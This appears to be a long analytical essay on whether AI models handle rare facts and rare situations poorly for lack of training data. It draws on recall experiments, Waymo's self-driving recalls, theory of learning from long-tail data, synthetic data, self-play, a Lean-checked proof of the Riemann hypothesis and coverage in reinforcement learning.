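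Li also found that newer models were no better at these questions than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy adjusted for size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month.

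In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found serious problems in the first version of Li's work. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code did not score models the way the text described. Correcting both problems cut Li's estimate of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the finding about newer models held in every check they tried. Li has since revised the scoring and the questions.

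This finding makes it less likely that the large models in Smith and colleagues' study did well only because they were trained on newer and better data. It also suggests that recent progress in training has improved reasoning much more than factual memory. But it does not measure sample efficiency directly, because Li held model size constant but not the number of times each fact appeared in the training data.

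### Facts on which sources disagree

Most tests give credit for a single answer, which can hide how much a model has missed. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, different sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 or 27 August 1910. They found the disagreements in web documents that developers' quality filters would normally discard, and checked that independent sources supported both answers. They told the models, which had no access to documents, to give every value they could recall.

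Kimi K3 did best of the 32 models, giving both answers on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. It failed on 2.4%, giving either no correct answer or a wrong one. Larger models improved mainly by giving at least one answer more often. Between the versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, failures fell from 81% to 9% of questions. The share with both answers rose from 2% to 32%, but the share with only one rose from 17% to 59%.

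Pan and colleagues then counted the documents in a public web collection that supported each answer. When the less common answer had one standard deviation more support (on a logarithmic scale), the share of models giving both answers was about 15 percentage points higher. The same increase in support for the more common answer was associated with fewer outright failures, but the share of cases in which models gave only one answer was about 14 points higher. Extra documents about a subject therefore seem to help with a rare detail only if they contain it.

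The low scores are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they appear. Some of the subjects are not obscure, and the 1,094 questions come from only about 400 separate disagreements. A model may also fail to give an answer it has stored. When Pan and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length before answering, the share of questions on which it gave both answers rose by 14 points, although reasoning cannot add facts to its training data.

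### Experiments that change how often a fact appears

All these comparisons of existing models show only correlation. Facts that appear often may also be simpler or stated in clearer sentences, and larger models may have had better training data. To find out whether frequency itself affects recall, researchers have to change how often a fact appears and retrain the model.

Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then removed every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly failed to learn those answers. The deleted documents made up about 30% of the text, so the second model was slightly worse in general, but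 that alone would not explain why the loss was concentrated on the questions with the most deleted documents.

The experiment shows that the documents caused the recall, but not how recall rises with each additional mention. That is difficult to measure with real facts because, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out, it is hard to estimate how common a fact is even with full access to the training data. Researchers therefore invent facts and control how often a model meets them.

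Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web text to make a billion-token mixture. Each biography gave the person's date of birth, university, employer and three other details, in varying order and wording. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Because they drew the names and details independently of the groups, the groups differed systematically only in how often their biographies appeared.

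Small models, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in training. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. This is the clearest support for premise 2, at least for isolated facts in small models.

The number of exposures a model needs also depends on how the developer trains it. Lu and Zhang repeated the training with less precise arithmetic, a common way to save computing power. The models then needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their average error in predicting ordinary text was only 2% higher. Common words and facts dominate that average, so a developer who tracks only it could overlook the loss of rare facts.

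These thresholds may not apply to the largest models. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions, so a frontier model might need far fewer than 100 exposures. But its training data is also thousands of times larger, which gives it more opportunity to overwrite what it has learned. *Facts in Stats* (2025) concludes from work with invented facts that a model must meet a fact in different wordings, and that repeating one sentence pattern is not enough.

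Storage capacity is unlikely to prevent a model from learning a single firm's facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if they meet each piece of knowledge 1,000 times, according to the summary in *Beyond Scaling* (2025). At that rate, if a firm had 100,000 private facts of 20 bits each, they would take up about a million parameters, a millionth of a trillion-parameter model. A developer with the firm's records could restate each fact in many ways until the model learned it, even if the records mentioned it only once.

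## Rare conditions in self-driving

The evidence that models need many examples comes from tests of factual recall, but driving is mostly a skill. Nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure journal without having seen it, but a driver who has never seen a mattress on the road can still steer around one. So Premise 2, that models learn rare cases badly because current training needs many examples, might be true of facts but not of driving. Driving is also easier to check than most skills, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and safety defects, and the regulators publish many of the reports.

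### Counting the events a fleet has never met

Suppose a kind of event happens on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 200 million miles would encounter it twice on average. If such events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the probability that the fleet never encounters it is e⁻², or about 14%. If there were 1,000 kinds of event this rare, the fleet would not encounter about 135 of them.

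Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, passed 200 million miles early in 2026. By the end of June, according to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At that distance, the same arithmetic gives these figures:

| How often each kind of event occurs | Expected encounters | Kinds never met, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million miles | 27 | 0 |
| Once in 100 million miles | 2.7 | 66 |
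| Once in a billion miles | 0.27 | 762 |
| Once in 10 billion miles | 0.027 | 973 |

The extra 71 million miles roughly halved the number of unseen kinds of event in the second row, from 135 to 66. For events that occur once in a billion miles, the number fell only from 819 to 762.

An event of one of the 66 unseen kinds would still occur about once every 1.5 million miles, which is the missing mass expressed per mile. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, about 27 of the 66 would occur for the first time in the next three months.

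A single encounter may not be enough to learn from. The small language models in Lu and Zhang's experiment needed dozens of exposures to recall most of the invented facts. If a driving model needed even ten encounters with an event that happens once in 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive a billion miles, which would take about five years at its mid-2026 pace.

People manage with far less driving experience. Waymo estimates that 220 million miles is more than 250 lifetimes of driving, so one person drives less than a million miles in a lifetime and would meet about nine of the 1,000 kinds of rare event. People handle the others by generalising. The number of unseen events is a problem for a driving model only to the extent that it cannot generalise as people do.

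### A good safety record in spite of the gaps

Waymo's crash figures suggest that its cars handle most of the situations they encounter. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

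Those are the company's own figures, but an independent comparison broadly agrees. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police, and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Crashes of all severities were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco and 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small.

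These numbers would be hard to explain if unfamiliar events regularly led to crashes. One possible reason they don't is that slowing down and stopping is a safe response to most surprises. A car can do this without knowing whether the thing ahead is a sofa or a llama. The response is much less useful where stopping is dangerous, as on a freeway, or where slowing down is not enough.

Waymo's comparison is limited because it excludes freeways and covers several years of software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so a mile driven two years ago may reveal little about the system on the road today (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

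### Why rarer cases may need disproportionately more data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data, whereas simple counting implies ten times as much. They lead Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Their argument starts with the many ordinary situations that have more than one right answer. A driver behind a double-parked van might pull round it or wait, and either may be fine, but a recording shows only one choice. Suppose a model already correctly gives each option a probability of 50%. The learning algorithm will still adjust it towards pulling round after a clip in which the driver did so, and towards waiting after a clip in which the driver waited. These adjustments cancel out on average but never exactly, and the remainder disturbs the numbers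 that store what the model has learned about rare cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a small artificial network that trains on one example at a time. Of its training examples, 90% are of this ambiguous, common type. The other 10% cover many rare cases, each with one right answer.

1. A rare case with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps. Each appearance pushes the model in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT.
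2. The common examples push it at random. Someone who takes 10,000 steps, each randomly left or right, typically ends up about 100 steps from the start. In the same way, T random pushes add up to only about √T.
3. The network's inputs have d dimensions, and each random push spreads over all of them. Only about 1/√d of it falls in the direction that matters for this rare case, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
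4. The ratio of signal to noise is pT ÷ √(T/d), or p√(Td). The model learns the case reliably only when this is at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²).

Because p is squared, making a case ten times rarer multiplies the required number of steps by 100. For a network with 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives:

| How often the case appears | Training steps needed | Appearances in that time |
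|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 billion | 1,000 |

One factor of ten comes from waiting for the case to turn up. The other comes from the noise that builds up during the longer wait, so a rarer case also has to appear more times to outweigh it.

They then extend the result from one case to the whole long tail by assuming that the probability of the i-th most common case is proportional to 1/i^β, where β is above 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. The share of cases the model has not learned then falls as T^(−(β−1)/2β), where T is the amount of data. Halving that share takes 16 times as much data if β is 2, and 1,024 times as much if β is 1.25.

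Much of this slowness would remain without noise, because even a perfect learner that needed to see each case only once would have to encounter the rare ones. To halve the probability that the next case is one it hasn't seen, it would need 4 times as much data in the lighter tail and 32 times as much in the heavier one. Noise squares those factors, to 16 and 1,024.

### Where the derivation falls short

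The formula may be right for the artificial network, but the network's design rules out generalisation between rare cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the right answers to these cases to be arbitrary, and suggest picking them at random. Learning one answer then gives no information about the others, just as knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. On real roads, a model that can avoid a fallen ladder has probably learned most of what it needs to avoid a fallen mattress. The derivation shows how badly this kind of training works for rare cases that have nothing in common, but doesn't establish how many cases on the road are like that.

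They also wrongly describe the obstacle as a fundamental limit of information. The hundredfold penalty comes from the training method. The right answer to each rare case never varies, so a program that stored every example with its answer would need only one copy of each.

T also doesn't have to mean miles driven. Every training step in the artificial network uses a fresh example, but a developer can show a model the same recording many times. If the developer finds its clips of a rare situation and shows them ten times as often, p rises tenfold and the number of steps required falls by a factor of 100. The developer would still need varied clips, because with too few the model might memorise those scenes without learning to handle the situation.

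Their evidence from real systems is weaker than it appears. They write that, under the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At an α of 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. But the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), gives an exponent of about 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. An exponent below 0.1 matches an earlier OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), which gives 0.095 for data.

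With an exponent of 0.28, the hundredfold improvement would take about 14 million times as much data, which is a trillionth or less of the figure Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give. But both exponents describe how well a model predicts text, not how quickly a car's mistakes become rarer, and the Chinchilla formula applies only to the part of the error that more data or a larger model can remove.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that their formula gives an exponent of 0.1 when β is 1.25. A β of about 2.3 would give 0.28. They did not measure β for driving, so the formula can fit either exponent, and the match is weak evidence for the formula.

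Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning, in which a model learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. The post ends by directing readers to Mobileye's own solution.

### School buses that the cars had already detected

Failures on real roads are a more direct test. If missing data causes them, we would expect a car to misinterpret the scene or to lack a suitable response. Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, describe what the cars had detected before they failed.

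In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected cars were stopping or had already stopped when their software determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. They then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

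Lack of data does not explain this fault well. The cars had detected the bus and begun the right manoeuvre. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. The older feature for keeping out of the way of buses had not caused the problem before. This illustrates Reimer's point, since millions of miles on the earlier software could not have revealed a fault that a new release introduced.

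Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, but the incidents continued. In a letter on file with NHTSA, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

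Waymo then tried to collect more data. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, offered it the use of buses and a parking lot in early December. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses of different makes, and they tested for four hours. In a statement published in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo confirmed that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing the results.

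Hafezizadeh said there were another two or three violations after the session. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24. The later violations are weak evidence that the new data didn't help, because Waymo may not have trained on it or updated the cars by then. The rate had also fallen from the 1.5 violations a week the district reported in the autumn, though the winter holidays probably explain some of the drop.

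The 12 January violation had a different cause from the one identified in the recall. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which had its lights flashing and its stop arms out.

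Here the software apparently could not determine on its own whether the lights were on, and more recordings of flashing lights might improve that ability. But the car had stopped, and a person made the final mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and records a little over 7,000 illegal passes of stopped buses a year, nearly all by human drivers. So there was plenty of footage, but it belonged to the district and its camera supplier, not to Waymo.

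The dispute was still open in November 2026, when NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

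### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, where it remained for days (Electrek, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The car had detected the water and the danger, so the immediate failure was again in deciding what to do. Waymo says the defect was that the car would slow but not stop on higher-speed roads. Slowing down is a sensible response to most unfamiliar things, but here the car slowed and still drove into the flood.

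A shortage of data could still have caused the decision. Deep water and a harmless layer of rainwater can look much the same from above, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in wet weather. A model might need many examples of flooded roads with measured depths to tell the two apart. Alternatively, engineers could write a cautious rule and accept some unnecessary stops. It is unclear from the filing whether the software lacked the knowledge to judge the water or gave too little weight to what it had detected.

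Waymo's temporary solution was to keep its cars away from places and weather in which flooding on fast roads was likely, much like answering "I don't know" to a question. Waymo also said it would limit access to areas at risk of flash floods, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). This approach depends on knowing in advance where roads will flood. The Next Web later reported another flood incident in Atlanta, where a storm had flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued its alert.

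Floods also show why a constant rate per mile is a poor assumption. Electrek reports an earlier flood incident in San Antonio about two weeks before the car ended up in the creek. Storms flood many roads at once, and conditions that are rare in a company's old territory may be common in a new city. Of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, 92 million were in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta, and the total does not include San Antonio. Ten million more miles in Phoenix might add very little data on flooded roads in Texas.

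### Construction zones on freeways

A third recall comes closer to a simple failure of recognition. On two days in April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they "did not recognize" the signs. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributes the May cases to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

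The seven incidents on one day also illustrate a risk that average crash rates can hide. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Human drivers vary, so one person's misreading of some cones is a poor guide to what the next driver will do.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software so that they would recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by the end of June. On 5 November, three Waymos still entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"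 warning*). It also cited a Waymo that tried to get past highway patrol cars as they slowed traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction incidents on Highway 101, and suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

The situations in the three recalls all occur far more often than once in 100 million miles. School buses stop every school day, and construction often closes freeway lanes. Premise 2 suggests that the worst failures should occur in situations the fleet has rarely encountered, and the recalls fit that poorly. But recalls are a biased sample, because a regulator is more likely to notice a fault that recurs, while a failure in a truly rare situation might appear only once, as an isolated crash. The recalls therefore show that a shortage of data is not the only obstacle, but they don't show what share of the remaining failures that shortage causes.

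### Finding rare cases in existing recordings

Developers can search a fleet's recordings for unusual events and train on those more heavily, so that rare cases make up a larger share of training than of driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI system called the Critic, which looks for poor driving in the millions of miles the company's cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers can then concentrate on the hardest cases it finds.

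Mobileye's approach is a more elaborate search. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that training for the lowest average error does almost nothing to correct a rare failure. For example, a system might always mishandle a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic, yet this would barely affect its average error because the situation is so uncommon. They propose that developers instead look for the kind of situation in which the model does worst on average across many variations.

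Their tool, Meteor, is an AI agent that works through the model's failures in roughly this way:

1. It proposes a cause. For example, a model may fail to notice pedestrians when something hides their legs or head.
2. It writes search queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs them on an index of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, has already described every clip in about 120 words and rated how rare it is.
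3. It tests the driving model on the clips it finds. If the model does much worse on them than on average, the agent accepts the explanation.
4. It adds those clips to the training. If there are too few, it generates artificial video of the same situation, perhaps at night or in snow.

The third step is useful because it separates real weaknesses from odd frames or wrong labels, which could otherwise mislead the training. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no measurements of how much Meteor improves driving. Meteor also starts from failures on the training set, so a kind of event missing from the recordings would not trigger a search, and it can correct only failures it can describe in words.

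In some cases, a rule could replace the examples. Waymo has a separate onboard system that checks each path its main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. A car can follow a rule to stay behind a stopped school bus without learning it from thousands of recordings, but it still has to detect that the bus has its lights on, which the car in Austin could not determine by itself.

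### Simulating what the fleet has not met

Simulation can produce events that no car in the fleet has recorded. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which traffic responds to the simulated car. If the car brakes because someone has cut across three lanes, the vehicles behind it brake too. This makes reinforcement learning possible, because the model's actions affect what happens next.

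In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes as they would appear to a car's cameras and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or see what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

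Waymo's cars may never have encountered an elephant, but many people have filmed elephants, and Genie 3 carries over some of what those videos contain. Waymo describes this as a way to explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". That weakens the argument that driving companies can learn about rare cases only from their own fleets.

One of the demonstrations showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Waymo published it about two months before the car in San Antonio drove into a flood. That does not mean the simulator failed, because the demonstration is no evidence that Waymo had trained its cars on flooded roads. The scene also showed still water on a quiet residential street, whereas the recall concerned faster roads.

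Training also requires more than realistic images of floods. The car in San Antonio had already detected the water, so more pictures of water might not have changed what it did. For a model to learn to stop, the simulation would have to represent what happens to a car that drives in, including the depth at which it loses its grip and begins to float. Internet videos show many cars in floods, but they seldom include the depth of the water or the speed of the current. Engineers could avoid the problem by penalising the model for entering any water that might be too deep, but they would then be supplying the right answer themselves. When Waymo filed the recall in May, three months after it presented the simulated flood, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

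## When a system can make its own training data

Simulated floods are one kind of synthetic data. According to Premise 3, systems often cannot make the missing data themselves. But developers train models on a great deal of synthetic data, and much of it helps. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, von Werra says synthetic data can help because developers can ground it in real material or check the results.

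Grounding means giving the model a real document to write from. When von Werra asked Claude for stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. A model asked about a more obscure event may invent most of the facts, but if the prompt includes a Wikipedia article, it uses the article's facts accurately.

The information in grounded text comes from the document. Rewording the document many times can help a model learn a rare fact, which eases the problem in premise 2. This doesn't address premise 1, because someone must already have the document.

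A model can learn from its own attempts when there is a way to check them. Suppose it fixes a certain software bug in 3 out of 100 attempts. The project's test suite identifies those three, and training on them makes similar fixes more likely. The information about which attempts were right comes from the tests, not the model. Von Werra adds that a model can also write new tests, which is usually easier than writing the fix.

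Checking a system's guesses does not solve the problem of arbitrary facts. A program that graded guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday would have to contain the birthday, so whoever built it would already have the missing data. Checking creates knowledge only where rules determine the answer or where the checker can observe the world.

### Chess and formal proofs

Chess is a clear example of a task that a system can learn without outside data. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a neural network set to random values, and it generated all its training games by playing against itself. The learning algorithm adjusted the network to predict the winner better and to favour the moves that looked best after a search through possible continuations. The games AlphaZero played inside a computer were real chess games, whereas a simulated flood only approximates a real one.

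Self-play also gives a system an opponent of equal strength, so even when both sides play terribly, any game that isn't a draw has a winner to learn from. The opponent improves at the same pace as the system. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which moves were less bad.

Formal mathematics has an equally reliable check. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of theorems, train it on the proofs Lean accepts, and move on to harder theorems.

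But a theorem does not start out easy the way an opponent in self-play does. If none of the model's attempts is a valid proof, a checker that only accepts or rejects proofs gives the model nothing to learn from.

Lean also checks only what someone has written in Lean. OpenAI had announced a result about fluid flow, with a proof in Lean and another in ordinary mathematical language. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs did not correspond. A developer who trained a model on the ordinary-language proof would have no guarantee that it was correct.

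### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every file compiled and passed Lean's checker. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

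Those theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms, not on measurements of the world. In Kalai and Vempala's terms, the Riemann hypothesis is a systematic fact. Nobody had to collect new data to settle it, so the proof refutes any version of premise 3 on which a model cannot go beyond what people have recorded. There are also other examples. According to Torres's summary of reporting in *Quanta Magazine*, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

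But the proof depended heavily on existing mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The first has a human-readable proof, and the Riemann proof comes last. According to Torres, Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem decades ago.

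A computer could in principle do without this literature by running every possible text through Lean until it reached a proof, but there are far too many texts to try. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, and even the shortened version of the proof that appeared on 25 November has about 76,000 lines. Lean can verify a finished proof, but Claude also needed some idea of what to try, and published mathematics is the obvious source.

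Alpöge's guidance mattered too. *Quanta* describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, although Alpöge says Claude was far ahead by the end. Anthropic described an earlier Claude result on the Riemann zeta function, the mathematical object at the centre of the hypothesis, as extending "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas". Measuring how much the literature contributed would require training a model without modern number theory and setting it the same problem.

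The proof shows how far a model can go with both an exact check and a large public literature, but it is not evidence that a check alone would be enough.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a starting point

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million tries, and the developer has it try 64 times and rewards correct solutions. The chance of at least one reward is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁶⁴, or about 0.00006. The chance rises quickly for problems that the model can already solve now and then:

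| Chance of success on each try | Chance of at least one success in 64 tries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 96% |

In the first row, a developer with 10,000 such problems would make 640,000 attempts on each pass through them and would probably see at most one success. The model would have almost nothing to learn from, even with a perfect checker.

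Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a precise measure of whether a model is ready for this kind of training. They begin with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a question and a checker keeps the best. Their coverage profile compares the model with a reference source of answers, such as an expert:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y|x) ÷ π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

- **x** is a question, and **y** is an answer drawn from the reference source.
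- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the source gives that answer to that question.
- **π̂(y|x)** is the probability that the model gives it.
- **N** is the number of tries.

The profile is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give, so a low value is good, despite the name. Suppose an expert uses a solution half the time and the model produces it once in 2,000 tries. The model is 1,000 times less likely than the expert to give that solution, so the solution counts as missing at N = 64 but not at N = 2,000.

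Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling, which picks the best of several answers, falls short of the source by an amount roughly proportional to this share when the number of tries is proportional to N. The proof does not cover reinforcement learning, for which they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that this is less well understood.

The coverage profile describes what a trained model can produce. It is connected to data coverage, which is what the training data contains, because a model trained to predict text tends to inherit the range of that text. Chen and colleagues assume that good answers appear in the data with at least some minimum probability, and see "little hope" for a task where they don't.

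Thin data coverage also makes a model's gaps more harmful. Suppose only 10% of the answers in the data are right, and the model misses 1% of all the answers. If all the answers it misses are right ones, it loses a tenth of the right answers.

Developers may not notice such a loss. In an experiment on paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that a model's average prediction error kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. Lu and Zhang's models likewise lost rare facts while their average error barely changed.

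### Rewards for partial success

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the importance of the starting point directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact sentence, a film quotation about a box of chocolates, and measured how often each model produced it before and after training:

| Model | Before | After |
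|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. Clay and colleagues also trained a copy of each model on the quotation before reinforcement learning, which raised the starting rates to between 8% and 43%. After reinforcement learning, all four copies produced it at least 92% of the time. Copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. This is good evidence that the starting probability itself matters, because each model and its copies differed only in that extra training.

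Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it didn't already have. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. As Clay and colleagues summarise that work, trained models solve more problems than the original models when both get a few tries at each problem, but the original models catch up when both get many. Clay and colleagues reply that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, and that a model can learn new behaviour if it gets credit for partial success.

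Their main evidence comes from a competition problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got it right 3.9% of the time before training, and 10.2% after training that rewarded only the right answer. The success rate reached 92.2% when Clay and colleagues had another language model give partial credit during training for any of five steps in a correct solution. Some of the trained model's solutions differed from the one the researchers had supplied.

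This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the model learned to solve something it couldn't solve before. Its starting success rate was 3.9%, or about one in 26 tries, so a batch of 64 tries would include a success 92% of the time. A copy trained to avoid the right answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it learned to complete more of the steps. The researchers also tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could solve others.

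The starting probability also doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the quotation and reached 99.9% with an all-or-nothing reward, while the mathematics model began at 3.9% and stalled at about 10%.

AlphaZero is better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, since it began with random play. But it had the rules of chess and an evenly matched opponent. In the mathematics experiment, partial credit was based on steps listed by people who already knew the solution, and those steps are themselves data. An accounting firm could list the steps of a month-end close in the same way. Mercor's experts wrote marking criteria for 160 such tasks. A developer could use similar criteria as rewards, but would need accountants to write them.

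### Training on unchecked output

Clay and colleagues also trained models with a reward that contained no information, by scoring their answers at random. This is close to training on unchecked output. After about 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, the accuracy of one model, OLMo 3, on school-level word problems had fallen from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. When the researchers used 10,000 varied prompts instead, all three scores collapsed.

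Training on random scores can seem to work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when it received random scores on a narrow set of mathematics prompts. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to say, and that this model already tended to say the right thing. Such training can make a good habit more consistent, but it adds no knowledge.

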